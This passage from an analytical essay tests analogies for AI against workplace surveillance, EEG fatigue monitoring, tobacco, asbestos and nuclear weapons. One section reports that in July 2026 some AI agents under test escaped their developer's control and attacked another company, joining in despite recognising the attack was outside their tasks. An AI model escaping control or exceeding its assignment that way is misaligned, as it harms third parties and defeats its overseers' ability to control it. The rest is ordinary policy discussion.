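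The meta-analyses give less support to the defence that monitoring raises productivity. Monitoring can work in particular cases. Siegel and colleagues cite an experiment in which airline captains saved fuel, especially when they had a target to meet. An employer who relies on this defence should have evidence about the specific job being monitored.

Employers can also get information about work without keeping a detailed record of each person. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, firms in Norway, Sweden and West Germany in the 1980s generally used electronic monitoring to measure groups. In Sweden, they sometimes monitored individuals if the union agreed the need was overwhelming. These firms used the same kind of computers as American ones. Much of the harm therefore depends on rules and bargaining power rather than the technology.

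### Chatbots and consent

More than a billion people now use AI chatbots, mostly because they want to. Someone asking a chatbot for a recipe has no supervisor watching, no quota to meet and no wage at stake, and can close the conversation without penalty. Taylor's methods did harm by putting a record of someone's work in the hands of a person with power over their livelihood. The comparison fails here because that feature is missing.

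Critics can point out that people also agreed to take polygraph tests, but applicants who refused could lose the chance of a job. The 1988 Act forbids employers even to suggest a test because Congress recognised that a request from an employer can work as an order. Consent means more when people know what they are agreeing to and can refuse without serious loss. Most people who use a chatbot at home can refuse without such a loss, but they may know little about what the company does with their conversations.

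That gap in knowledge is a good reason to demand privacy protections. A freely chosen product can also do harm by giving people bad advice or taking up too much of their time. But those complaints need evidence of their own, which a history of coerced workers doesn't provide.

### Workers told to use AI

The same chatbot can raise different issues when an employer requires it. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, said in August 2025 that he had dismissed engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI coding tools by his deadline. Those engineers could refuse only by risking their jobs, so the millions of other people who use such tools by choice are no evidence that the engineers consented.

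Requiring staff to use a tool is not surveillance, and employers have long required particular machines and programs. Workers reported largely positive experiences with AI in the European Commission's *Survey results show that one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025). A minority may dislike the tools but have to use them, but the overall result makes it hard to argue that AI at work is oppressive in itself.

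The comparison becomes much closer when the employer records how staff use the tool and judges them by it. Business versions of chatbots can give an employer access to employees' conversations, which may reveal what someone doesn't understand or how long a task took. A manager who ranks staff by how many questions they ask a chatbot is doing much the same thing as one who counts their keystrokes. The count is also a bad measure, because an employee can raise it by asking pointless questions.

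Taylor also took the planning of work away from workers and gave it to managers, which doesn't require any surveillance. An engineer who uses an AI agent to write routine code but decides what to build still plans the work, while an employee who has to carry out steps a chatbot has chosen, in the order it gives them, no longer does. For that employee the chatbot has become algorithmic management, even if the same program is only a convenience for a coworker.

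## Brain monitoring by employers

Some employers already measure workers' brain activity to estimate how tired or attentive they are. Muhl and Andorno (2023), in *Neurosurveillance in the workplace*, suggest that this may be the latest stage of workplace surveillance, after cameras, phone tracking and email monitoring. The devices are neurotechnology, meaning equipment that records or alters nervous system activity. Critics can use them as the source case in an analogy with other workplace AI, but much of what people fear from them has not happened yet.

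### From brain signals to a score

Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure the small voltages that large groups of nerve cells produce near the brain's surface. Clinics and laboratories may use up to 256 electrodes with conductive gel, according to Elinfonet's *Are You Ready for Workplace Brain Scanning?*. Workplace devices have far fewer electrodes and no gel. SmartCap, a band that fits inside a cap or helmet, records two channels through conductive thread that touches the forehead.

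Software then separates the signal into frequency bands, such as theta (4 to 8 cycles per second), alpha (8 to 12) and beta (13 to 30), and looks for patterns that accompany fatigue or inattention. *The state of the art in assessing mental fatigue in the cockpit* (Hamann, van Klaren and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which alpha activity in one region rose up to 20 seconds before people made mistakes. SmartCap classifies the most recent 12 seconds of signal, second by second, on a scale from 1 (fully alert) to 5 (asleep). If a driver stays at level 4 for two minutes, the system sends the employer an alarm, according to a case study in *Smart digital systems for improving workers' safety and health*, a report commissioned by EU-OSHA, the European Union's workplace safety agency.

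Hamann and colleagues find that stress, drowsiness and a heavy workload can produce the same patterns as fatigue. Blinking, tense muscles and head movements also distort the signal, and the distortion tends to increase as people tire. Most of the research comes from simple laboratory tasks, and the review warns against assuming that the results apply to real work.

The evidence on SmartCap is mixed. *SmartCap Validation* (Bongers, 2015) presents an assessment by sleep researchers at the University of Chile, requested by a division of the Chilean copper company Codelco. Bongers was the chief technology officer of the company that made the device. In the laboratory, the band's signal closely resembled that of medical equipment. In data from two mining companies, fatigue scores rose at night, as they should. But two operators on the night shift had very different scores, and the researchers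 could not tell whether one was less fit to work or just had different brain signals.

They also estimated how many alarms would be false, using results from an earlier laboratory test in which people had to keep responding to a signal. In 6.25 per cent of the data, people failed to respond for at least 12 seconds and had almost certainly fallen asleep. At one setting, SmartCap detected 94.74 per cent of these lapses and correctly ignored 82.11 per cent of the other periods. The calculation is the same as for the polygraph, and the share of alarms that are correct is

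(0.0625 × 0.9474) / (0.0625 × 0.9474 + 0.9375 × 0.1789) ≈ 26 per cent.

About 74 per cent of alarms would therefore be false. If lapses took up only 1 per cent of the time, 95 per cent of alarms would be false. The Chilean researchers cautioned that the laboratory figures don't apply directly to a mine, because the device combines many readings before it sounds an alarm. An alarm that sounds when there is no lapse can also be a correct warning that one is likely.

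Hitachi Construction Machinery advertises that its *Smart Cap* has "96.7% effectiveness" at identifying a worker's ability to resist sleep, but a buyer can't tell from that figure how many alarms will be false. Bongers's *A method for external validation of fatigue monitoring technologies* acknowledges that the industry has no standard way to validate such devices in the field. A false alarm does a driver little harm if it leads to a short break, but a lot if it goes on a disciplinary record.

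### Who uses it

The best-documented use is in mining. In 2012 an Australian mine made SmartCap headbands compulsory for the operators of 83 haul trucks and sent the alarms to a control room. EU-OSHA reports that fatigue incidents fell almost to zero. But the mine already had a fatigue programme, and the case study mentions no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the fall the headbands caused.

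Unionised workers at Rio Tinto's Hail Creek mine in Queensland refused to wear brain-monitoring devices in 2015 because they feared management would use them to punish workers, according to Farahany in *This is the battle for your brain at work*. EU-OSHA mentions a phrase for this fear, "get tired and get fired".

The fear has some basis, because a small group of workers sets off most of the alarms. According to EU-OSHA, between 4 and 7 per cent of a workforce account for 75 per cent of risk events. The average person in that group therefore has about 40 to 72 times as many as the average coworker outside it. Some of these people benefit from the warning because they discover that they have sleep apnoea, which is treatable. But an employer who dismissed the workers with the most alarms would dismiss many of them for an illness, and perhaps some for an unusual brain signal.

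Emotiv, a company in San Francisco, sells an office device called the MN8, which looks like ordinary earbuds and has one electrode for each ear. Fortune covered its launch in *These Brain Specialists Have Built Ear Pods to Help You Tune in* (2019). Farahany writes that Emotiv and the software company SAP built a system that sends feedback on attention and stress to workers and their managers. In Emotiv's example, the system detects that a data scientist's attention is flagging and suggests a walk or a short meditation.

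In 2018 the *South China Morning Post* reported that Chinese companies were putting sensors in workers' caps to detect depression, anxiety and rage, and that some had done so since 2014. Fortune (2018) repeated an estimate that the sensors had raised revenue at one power grid by 2 billion yuan, or $315 million, but a grid's revenue also depends on prices and demand. The Verge's *Brain-scanning in Chinese factories probably doesn't work* said that false positives were likely and cast doubt on whether the companies were using the caps at all.

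Most figures on how common brain monitoring is come from sellers, and some conflict. Harvard Gazette's *Fighting for our cognitive liberty* gives Farahany's figure of 5,000 companies using SmartCap, but Wenco (2021), which had just bought the product, reported just over 5,000 users. Wenco had no reason to understate its sales, so its figure is more credible for that date. Emotiv has advertised that more than 5,000 people across 1,200 companies chose its consumer product. That is about four people per company, which doesn't suggest that employers were requiring whole offices to wear it. The UK's data regulator predicted in 2023 that workplace use would grow significantly within five years, but on the available evidence it is still rare outside mining and transport.

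Employers can also find new uses for a device they bought for safety. Wenco (2026) now promotes a single screen that shows operators' alertness next to the productivity of their machines, so that managers can correlate the two.

### Cognitive liberty and its limits

Nita Farahany, who teaches law and philosophy at Duke University, is the best-known writer on the subject. She argues for a human right to cognitive liberty, a term that the neuroethicist Wrye Sententia and the lawyer Richard Glen Boire coined. Farahany defines it as self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences. It includes a right to use neurotechnology as well as a right to be free from interference, so she doesn't call for a general ban.

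She accepts headsets when workers choose to wear them and control the data. Workers who learn when their attention wanders can plan their day better, and she thinks more productive workers can bargain for higher pay. She also sees a case for tracking fatigue in dangerous jobs, and argues that a band that detects only tiredness may intrude less than a camera that films a driver all day. She opposes monitoring that managers impose and use to punish people. She also expects it to backfire, because workers under constant watch will try to avoid even the short mental breaks that help them think.

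OnLabor, a blog about labour law, would allow less than Farahany. It argues that employers should not be able to "read" workers' minds at all, and proposes banning the collection of brain data at work except where it is truly indispensable, as American law bans most polygraph tests by private employers. Both may accept monitoring for haul truck drivers, but Farahany would also let office workers opt in, while OnLabor would bar employers from asking them to.

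Muhl and Andorno give the best reason for the stricter rule, which is that a choice can stop being free once some people have made it. In their invented example, the owner of a fashion company with 120 employees reads about Taylor's methods and orders everyone to wear an EEG helmet. After a union vote ends in a tie, he makes the helmet optional and offers a 15 per cent raise to anyone who wears it, so workers who decline earn 13 per cent less than otherwise identical colleagues who accept. Two months later he also gives the wearers first choice of shifts and holidays, and better prospects of promotion.

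They add that consent has to be informed, and people cannot know everything their brain signals might reveal, now or when better software analyses the same recording years later. They would forbid employers to use data about cognitive abilities in hiring, promotion or dismissal. Farahany could fairly reply that the fashion company broke her conditions, since the owner saw the data and rewarded people for it, but those conditions are hard to enforce if an employer can offer rewards for sharing.

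### What the law protects

In 2021 Chile became the first country to amend its constitution to protect brain activity. *Workplace Neurosurveillance* (Sosa Navarro, 2026) places the amendment at the start of a series of national and state laws. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete the brain data of Guido Girardi, a former senator who had bought one of its headsets. Because Girardi was a customer rather than an employee, the ruling doesn't settle what an employer may require. Farahany points out that an employee can waive the constitutional protection.

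Colorado and California passed laws on neural data in 2024, and Montana followed in 2025. Colorado's privacy act doesn't cover people acting as employees. California's covers employees, but it mainly gives them rights over their data, such as limiting some uses, and doesn't forbid employers to collect it. In *Brain Monitoring Could Be the Dystopian Future of Work*, Brandt-Rauf suggests a different model, the 2008 US law against genetic discrimination. A similar law could stop employers from dismissing workers who refuse to hand over brain data.

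UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It warns against using the technology to monitor employees' productivity or build profiles of them.

Experts disagree about how far European law restricts brain monitoring at work. Farahany writes that employers in Europe are generally free to adopt it, because data protection law accepts efficiency as a legitimate reason for collecting data. Muhl reads the same law more strictly in *The challenge of wearable neurodevices for workplace monitoring* (2024). She argues that raw EEG counts as health data because it can contain signs of epilepsy or Parkinson's disease, and employers may process health data only under narrow exceptions. Official guidance also states that employees are almost never free to refuse their employer. An employer could still justify monitoring fatigue in a dangerous job, after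 showing that less intrusive methods were not enough. The EU's ban on inferring emotions at work doesn't cover fatigue.

The European Court of Human Rights has not ruled on brain monitoring. In a 2017 case about a Romanian employer who read an employee's messages, the court asked whether the employee had been warned, how far the monitoring went and whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Muhl and Andorno expect the fashion company's helmets to fail that test, since the owner could have set goals and held appraisals instead.

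### An invented case as a source

Anyone who compares AI with Taylor's stopwatch can check what employers did and what happened to the workers. The record may weaken the argument, as the 1899 report on the pig iron trial did. In an invented case, the author decides what happens. Muhl and Andorno chose to have the helmets in their story improve concentration and productivity, and the owner gets the idea partly from the reports about Chinese factories, which may not be true.

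Readers can use an invented case to test a moral principle by changing one detail, such as who sees the data, and asking whether they still object. This test can support the conclusion that a practice would be wrong, but not a prediction that employers will adopt the practice or that workers will suffer a particular harm.

Surveys show that many people share the intuition. Farahany's laboratory asked 110 Americans whose access to their brain data worried them most, and they named employers far more often than governments, insurers or hackers. Muhl and Andorno cite another survey in which people saw benefits in monitoring themselves but disliked the idea of such devices at work. These results show what people fear, but the evidence of harm comes from older kinds of electronic monitoring, which are modestly linked to stress.

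### The headset and the assistant

Suppose one employer requires office staff to wear a headset that scores their attention. Another requires staff to write with an AI assistant that saves every draft, including deleted sentences, and rates their effort by how often they revise. In both offices, managers see the results, anyone who refuses loses their job, and nobody has shown that the scores are valid. The two cases are closely comparable, and both employers are doing something wrong. That verdict may change if one of these conditions changes.

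| What changes | Headset | AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Workers can switch it off | Better, if managers don't penalise the gaps | Better, on the same condition |
| Only the worker sees the data | Acceptable if wearing it is also optional | Acceptable; the log is just a record of earlier versions |
| Refusal costs nothing | Acceptable if workers who refuse get equal pay and prospects | Acceptable on the same condition |
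| The inference is valid | Fairer, but more intrusive | Fairer ratings, but managers still see the drafts |

Keeping the data from managers makes the largest difference, because they can't punish or reward people for a score they never see. A device that never sends managers the data protects workers better than a promise not to look at it. Meta's staff learned this when they found out that colleagues could access their recordings.

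An attention score that is wrong half the time is unfair to the workers it misjudges. A headset that was always right would remove that unfairness, but it would strengthen the privacy objection, because managers would have accurate information about a state of mind that workers did not choose to disclose.

The earbuds and the assistant also differ in what they reveal. Emotiv states that its earbuds cannot read thoughts or feelings, whereas the assistant's log of drafts may contain a complaint about the boss that a worker typed and then deleted. In that respect the assistant is more intrusive, even though workers don't wear it. But a worker who knows about the log can keep some thoughts private by not typing them. Workers have little control over their alpha waves, so they have no similar way to protect themselves from the earbuds.

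The purpose of monitoring can justify it even when workers who refuse would lose their jobs. A driver who falls asleep in a haul truck may kill someone else, so a mine can reasonably require a fatigue monitor if it works well enough to prevent accidents and less intrusive methods don't. The monitor should warn the driver first, and the mine should not use the scores to discipline workers or compare their output. SmartCap does show drivers their own fatigue level before the employer gets an alarm, but Wenco's combined screen makes it harder to guarantee that the scores won't be used in those other ways. A hospital could similarly justify saving drafts of prescriptions to trace a dangerous mistake, but not to rank doctors by how often they change their minds.

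### AI that workers control

The comparison fails when critics extend it to AI that workers choose and control, such as a private chatbot account that an accountant pays for and uses to check a formula. Farahany accepts even a brain-scanning headset if the worker chooses and controls it, so someone who shares her view can't cite brain monitoring as a reason to object to the chatbot.

The accountant also has more to gain, because a chatbot can do part of the work, while a headset can only measure a person's work or state of mind. The accountant is less certain to benefit from the time saved. Farahany's argument about bargaining power applies best to someone who is more productive than colleagues, and an employer who learns that everyone is faster may raise the targets, as Taylor did.

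Control depends on the device as well as on who chose the tool. If the accountant opens the same private account on a work laptop that takes screenshots, the employer may be able to read the conversation. The comparison with surveillance then applies to the laptop's software, and removing the chatbot would not stop the surveillance.

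## Trying rival comparisons

Someone who compares AI only with eugenics, or only with Taylor's stopwatch studies, has largely decided in advance which harms to look for, so one of the seven steps is to try rival comparisons.

Choosing a comparison for Meta's recordings of its staff can mean taking a position on who should control the recordings before discussing what is in them. Matthijs Maas's LawAI survey of 55 AI analogies describes four common ways of talking about data. If data is like oil, it belongs to whoever extracts it, so the recordings are Meta's. If it is like labour, the employees who produced it have a claim to payment. People who liken data to sunlight want everyone to share it and tend to play down privacy, while those who liken it to a public utility want an institution such as a trust to look after it.

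Maas warns of three risks in using analogies without reflection. People who settle on one analogy forget that others were available and would have suggested different rules. An analogy can also mislead people by leaving out an important feature of the technology or implying a feature it lacks. And it can keep them from understanding the technology on its own terms. In the early 1950s, for instance, Soviet ideologists attacked cybernetics, and philosophers rejected its comparison of people with machines. The view that computers were only "tools to think with" became dominant, and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987.

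A second comparison is most useful when it could lead to a different conclusion from the first. When researchers debated whether to publish AI systems that people might misuse, some compared AI to open science, in which everyone shares their findings. Others compared it to computer security, where publishing a flaw has usually helped defenders repair it. Both comparisons favoured publication, but Maas thinks both may be wrong about AI, because the weaknesses people exploit with it are often social and hard to repair.

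Eugenics is not among the 55 analogies, and surveillance comes up mainly under the heading of AI as a tool for concentrating power. The survey shows that there are many alternatives, though it isn't exhaustive.

### Whether comparisons change minds

The best-known evidence that a comparison can change opinions comes from *Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011). In one experiment, 485 students read a short report on crime in an invented city. Every report gave the same statistics, but some described crime as a beast and others as a virus. In the "beast" group, 74 per cent proposed enforcement, such as more police or prisons, compared with 56 per cent in the "virus" group. In a second experiment, the two reports differed by only one word, and the figures were 71 and 54 per cent.

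A common measure of such effects is Cohen's *w*, which is 0 if the metaphor makes no difference. By convention, 0.1 is a small effect and 0.3 a medium one. It is

*w* = √(χ²/*N*),

where χ² is the result of a standard test for a difference between groups and *N* is the number of people. In the first experiment χ² was 13.94 for 455 usable answers, which gives a *w* of about 0.18. Few people noticed the influence. Only 3 per cent of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the report, and most of the others pointed to the statistics.

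Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers did not find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They ran four experiments, one in the Netherlands and three in the United States, and added a neutral version of the report that called crime a "problem". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever word the report used. The first three experiments had less than a 30 per cent chance of detecting a small effect, but the fourth was large enough to detect one and still found none.

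The original researchers, Thibodeau and Boroditsky, replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that the result depended on how one classified a single answer, setting up neighbourhood watch programmes. They asked people to rate this policy from 0 (pure social reform) to 100 (pure enforcement), and the average was 37, down from 59 in their earlier research. When they counted the policy as reform, they found an effect of the metaphor in data from the fourth experiment by Steen and colleagues. Reclassifying an answer after a failed replication invites suspicion, but they also ran a new experiment without this answer, and the effect appeared again among 521 people. A metaphor can probably shift some people's opinions a little, but not reliably.

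The timing of a comparison may matter too. In another of the 2011 experiments, the metaphor came at the end of the report and had no detectable effect on what people wanted to investigate. That test had fewer than 200 participants, so it could easily have missed a small effect, but the result is still a reason to describe an AI system before comparing it to anything.

There is less evidence about metaphors for AI itself. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (*From tools to thieves*, 2025) asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works, and collected almost 12,000 usable answers between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of these into 20 groups. About 10 per cent of people compared AI to a tool, 10 per cent to a brain and 9 per cent to a search engine. Only 57 people, or 0.5 per cent, compared it to a thief. None of the groups was about eugenics or surveillance, but people asked how AI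 works are probably more likely to compare it to machines than to political movements.

People who compared AI to a god or a brain tended to trust it more, and those who compared it to a thief tended to trust it less. The metaphors, together with how warm, competent and human-like they made AI seem, helped predict people's trust in AI and their willingness to use it. But the survey cannot show that the metaphors caused these attitudes, because someone who already distrusts AI is more likely to call it a thief. To test whether they did, researchers would have to assign metaphors at random, as in the crime experiments.

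### Tobacco and petroleum

The comparison with tobacco and petroleum is largely about who pays for research, so it raises different questions from the comparison with eugenics. Guest and colleagues released their paper in 2025, and *Digital Culture & Education* has since published it. Co-author Iris van Rooij says in Radboud University's account that the AI industry funds a lot of academic research on AI, which risks distorting scientific knowledge.

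The historical record supports the claim about the older industries. Tobacco companies built relationships with academics who might testify in court that the causes of cancer were uncertain, according to *When Is It Okay to Ban Research (Funding)*. This helped the industry delay regulation of a product that killed an estimated 100 million people in the twentieth century. Oil companies later did something similar. A 1998 memo from the American Petroleum Institute, an industry association, proposed paying for research to undercut the prevailing science of climate change. *Fossil fuel industry influence in higher education* (Hiltner, 2024) quotes a 1978 manual for regulated industries that recommended hiring leading experts or giving them grants, but warned that "it must not be too blatant". CAAD's *A Billion Little Lies* (2026) reports that fossil fuel companies have given universities more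 than $1 billion since 2010, and describes a study recommending that universities treat these companies as they treat tobacco companies.

In both the older cases and AI, companies pay for research that could affect their sales. Documents from the older cases show that companies meant to influence the results. Van Rooij makes the weaker claim that there is a risk of this in AI. To show that the same thing is happening with AI, someone could compare the conclusions of industry-funded and independent researchers who study the same question, or find similar documents.

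Tobacco companies mainly wanted researchers to cast doubt on a harm, while AI companies may gain more from research that exaggerates what their products can do. But a researcher's need for the next grant can lead to either kind of distortion, so the comparison is still a good reason to ask who paid for a study of AI, whether it concerns a chatbot or hiring software.

In an earlier abstract, posted by Leiden University, Guest and colleagues also make a broader comparison, listing tobacco, combustion engines and social media as products that people adopted uncritically or had imposed on them. They complain that software updates now include chatbots that nobody at the university agreed to.

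The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects to this part of the argument in Replication Index's *Against the "Against"*, a reply written with help from ChatGPT. He agrees that uncritical adoption is dangerous but says the paper treats all use of AI as uncritical. He gives four examples of critical use. Students can question a chatbot about statistical models, practise arguing with it, or have it explain a difficult text before they read the original. Researchers who, like Schimmack, are not native English speakers can use it to polish their writing so that reviewers judge their ideas instead of their fluency.

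These examples show where the comparison with cigarettes fails. Thinking critically about smoking doesn't protect a smoker from the smoke, but a student who checks a chatbot's answers can avoid many of its mistakes. Schimmack has shown that the harm from a chatbot depends on how people use it. He hasn't refuted the worry that students who rely on AI won't develop their own skills, because he offers no measurements of how much his students learn.

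Petroleum is a better comparison for harms that careful use doesn't prevent. A careful driver still pollutes the air other people breathe, and a careful student still uses a system that consumes electricity. Schimmack's reply doesn't address this, or the point about research funding. Anyone making the comparison would still need evidence of how large the harm is, because almost everything a university does uses some energy.

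The argument is out of date in one respect. The proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026 shows that AI can produce academic work of real quality, as the industry claims and contrary to Radboud University's account. Tobacco companies falsely claimed that their products were healthy, so critics who want to compare AI companies' marketing with theirs now need a better example of a false claim.

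### Asbestos and leaded petrol

Asbestos is a useful rival comparison for people who think a product's benefits settle the matter. Bjarnason's *They ban products, don't they?* describes two people discussing something cheap and extremely effective that critics wrongly call useless. One assumes they mean language models, but the other is talking about asbestos. Bjarnason answers the claim that nobody can ban progress by arguing that language models are products, and that governments have banned asbestos and leaded petrol, though it took them a long time.

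Bjarnason is right that a useful product can still be banned. But his two examples cannot show that societies ban whatever does far more harm than good, because he chose products that governments did ban. Cigarettes have killed more people than most banned products, yet they are still sold in most countries. The comparison also doesn't show that language models do more harm than good, which would require evidence about language models themselves.

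The mechanism of harm is different too. Asbestos fibres damage the lungs of people who inhale them, often causing disease decades later, whatever the builder intended. Maas notes that the comparison with asbestos also influenced early debates about nanotechnology. It had a precise basis there, because some carbon nanotubes are long, thin fibres like those of asbestos, and toxicologists could test in animals whether they did similar damage. Nobody has identified a harmful feature, comparable to the asbestos fibre, that all AI systems share. A program that infers character from faces and one that translates leaflets can do harm in completely different ways.

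Leaded petrol may be the more helpful example. Governments removed the lead and let people go on driving. They could do this because the lead was a separate ingredient and refiners had substitutes for it. Anyone using this comparison has to say which part of an AI system is the lead. In hiring software, it might be the score the system derives from an applicant's photograph, which an employer could remove while still using software to arrange interviews. If the harm comes from something the system can't work without, as Qadri and colleagues argue about language models and lost sources, the comparison with asbestos fits better.

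The delay is the most worrying part of the asbestos story, because builders had put the material into millions of buildings before governments restricted it, and removing it is expensive and dangerous. An organisation that builds its routines around an AI system could also find it hard to stop using the system if evidence of harm appeared later. This is a reason to look for harm early and keep a way to stop using the system, even if it later turns out to be harmless.

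### Nuclear weapons

Companies lead the development of AI, which is mostly software with many civilian uses, while governments built the first nuclear weapons from scarce materials. Critics often dismiss the comparison between the two because of such differences. The political scientist Sophia Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Her paper *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* argues that the comparison can still be useful in three ways.

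The comparison with nuclear weapons supplies concepts. During the Cold War, mutual assured destruction meant that neither superpower could attack the other without being destroyed in return. Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors adapted this idea into "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which states hold back from a race for dominance because rivals could sabotage their AI projects. The old concept can help readers see that the new one relies on the threat of disabling computers instead of destroying cities.

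Failures in nuclear history also provide warnings. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one of the works Hatz reviews concludes that Soviet leaders saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same work warns that rivals are unlikely to accept an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. This lesson depends on how governments behave when they distrust each other, so the differences between uranium and software hardly affect it.

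The philosopher Toby Ord draws another warning from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Soviet spies obtained its secrets despite extreme security. Ord concludes that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build a powerful system, because rivals would be close behind, leaving them little time for it.

Finally, the comparison can widen the range of policies that people take seriously. Between 1944 and 1951, physicists and officials proposed that countries hand control of nuclear technology to an international organisation. None of these plans succeeded, but they are a precedent for discussing equally ambitious controls on AI.

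When researchers want to copy a nuclear policy directly, the differences matter much more. Some propose controlling advanced computer chips the way governments control uranium, because both are physical and come from few suppliers. But chips aren't radioactive, so inspectors would find them harder to detect. And once a developer releases a trained model, people can copy it without making any chips, while uranium has no close parallel to this.

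Hatz's conclusion is limited by her choice of works. She included only those that made recommendations for AI, and excluded those that didn't engage sufficiently with a nuclear case or theory. Her review therefore covers the more careful part of the literature, where we would expect writers to use the analogy to draw lessons. She shows what they use it for, but not whether the lessons are correct. Some of them warn that nuclear weapons were invented only once, and that we can't see how it would have gone otherwise.

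### Whether the same defence covers eugenics

A critic of AI could borrow Hatz's argument and say that the comparison with eugenics is useful even if AI isn't much like eugenics. The argument works for some uses of the comparison. People can learn from the history of eugenics to distinguish a false measurement from a wrong aim, and can apply that distinction to hiring software without believing that its makers are eugenicists. AI researchers who are deciding whether to correct a company's false claims can also take a warning from the Genetical Society's decision in 1934 not to let its committee answer press claims about heredity.

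The comparison may also widen the range of policies people consider. Stark and Hutson, for example, want lawmakers to abolish physiognomic AI rather than improve it, and the history of forced sterilisation makes it easier to see why someone might reject a practice outright. But the comparison can also narrow that range, because people who accept that a system is eugenic are unlikely to consider conditions under which it might be acceptable.

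Starting a useful conversation isn't a sufficient defence of the statement that AI is eugenics. Someone who calls a product eugenic is accusing the people who make or use it of a serious wrong, whereas a researcher who adapts the concept of deterrence isn't accusing anyone. The accusation is justified only if the product shares the features that made eugenics wrong.

The same goes for predictions. A historian can use the Baruch Plan as a warning without claiming that an AI treaty will fail. But the argument that AI will lead to the abuses of eugenics depends on the cause of those abuses being present in both cases, a similarity that Hatz's three uses don't require.

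### AI systems that act outside their instructions

Some AI systems can now do things that their users didn't choose, and the comparisons with eugenics, the stopwatch, the lie detector and the EEG headset all leave this out. In each of those cases, people used a tool or a procedure on other people. The stopwatch could give a wrong time, but it couldn't act on its own.

AI agents sometimes do things they were not assigned to do. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that, in July 2026, several models OpenAI was testing escaped its control and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks.

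By this report's test for disanalogies, the difference doesn't affect the comparison with physiognomy. If a company rejects applicants because of a photo score, the harm is the same whether or not some other AI system has disobeyed its developers. But the difference does matter for AI agents. Someone who thinks about them only in terms of eugenics or surveillance will look for a person who wants to control others and try to restrain that person. Restraining someone wouldn't have been enough in July, because nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face.

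The history of workplace surveillance could even suggest the wrong precaution for AI agents. Recording everything workers do can cause stress and give employers too much power. A general rule against detailed monitoring would protect workers, but it would also make AI agents harder to control, because such records are one of the main ways people discover that an agent has gone beyond its task.

Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, argue that people who classify AI as a product, a platform or infrastructure have fallen into an "analogy trap". They think certain advanced systems are no longer just instruments of existing institutions, and that policymakers should treat them as a fourth kind of actor in society, alongside people, states and enterprises. They say this claim is about what the systems do and doesn't imply consciousness or legal personhood.

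Many of their examples are not very convincing. They mention systems that screen job applicants and decide on loans, but a bank that lets software refuse loans has chosen to do so and can switch the software off. The Hugging Face attack is better evidence, because the agents did something their developer had not assigned. Even so, OpenAI built the agents and decided to run them. Calling an AI system an actor shouldn't make it easier for a company to avoid responsibility for what the system does.

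Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues also rely on a comparison, modelling the new actor partly on states and enterprises. An older rival comparison is the animal, one of Maas's 55. A guard dog can bite someone without an order, and its owner may still be responsible. This comparison allows for both independent behaviour and human responsibility. It fails where an agent's abilities matter, because a dog can't write software or read the rules of its own test.

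The comparison with tobacco is still relevant here because Guest and colleagues' question about independence also applies to the evidence about AI agents. The history of cigarettes can't help anyone predict how an agent will behave. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models. Although it stands by its findings, it acknowledges that it didn't want to discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls during drafting and editing.

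| Source case | Shared property | What the comparison reveals | What it hides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eugenics | Institutions act on a doubtful ranking of people | Why better accuracy may not make a ranking acceptable | Uses of AI that rank nobody |
| Taylor's stopwatch | An employer holds a detailed record of each person's work | How such a record gives the employer more power | Tools that people choose and control |
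| Lie detector | An examiner infers a state of mind and has no better test to check it | How many innocent people can fail a screening test | Tasks whose results people can check |
| Tobacco and petroleum | Companies fund research that affects their sales | Why it matters who paid for a study | Benefits that depend on careful use |
| Asbestos | People adopt a useful product before they understand its harm | Why usefulness doesn't rule out a ban | Differences between AI systems |
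| Nuclear weapons | Rival states compete over a dangerous technology | Why rivals may reject an agreement that preserves one side's lead | Everyday uses, and how easily people can copy software |
| Guard dog | It can act without an order while someone remains responsible for it | Who should answer for harm that nobody ordered | Abilities that no animal has |

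## Turning a comparison into a rule

Once a comparison has passed these tests, a rule based on it should change the property that causes the harm. Otherwise, legislators may copy a remedy from the source case that leaves the harmful part of the AI system unchanged. Maas warns in the LawAI survey that unreflective analogies can lead to ineffective or even dangerous laws, especially once an inappropriate analogy becomes entrenched.

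### Matching remedies to properties

A ban on a particular use makes sense when the harm would remain even if the system were accurate. The history of forced sterilisation supports such bans, including a ban on choosing employees by their faces.

If the harm comes from a doubtful measure, a government can require proof that the measure works. The comparisons with "feeble-mindedness" and the polygraph both support this, but proof takes a lot of data. Suppose that a score has a correlation of *r* with how well people later do their jobs. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this with the usual statistical test, a researcher needs the records of about

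*n* = 7.85 / *r*²

employees, or 785 if *r* is 0.1. Few employers hire that many people for the same job, so the duty would have to fall mainly on the companies that sell the software. They profit from a favourable result, and the history of tobacco research is a good reason to have someone else carry out the study.

When a tool intrudes on people by being accurate, as a headset does when it correctly reads a worker's attention, it is better to restrict who may see the result, because validating the tool would not reduce the intrusion.

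The dispute over Taylor's stopwatch supports giving workers a say in monitoring. The moulders at Watertown objected to being timed at all, so the right to bargain over timing might have helped them, while a more accurate watch would not have. Swedish unions had something like this right in the 1980s, when employers who wanted to monitor individuals sought the union's agreement.

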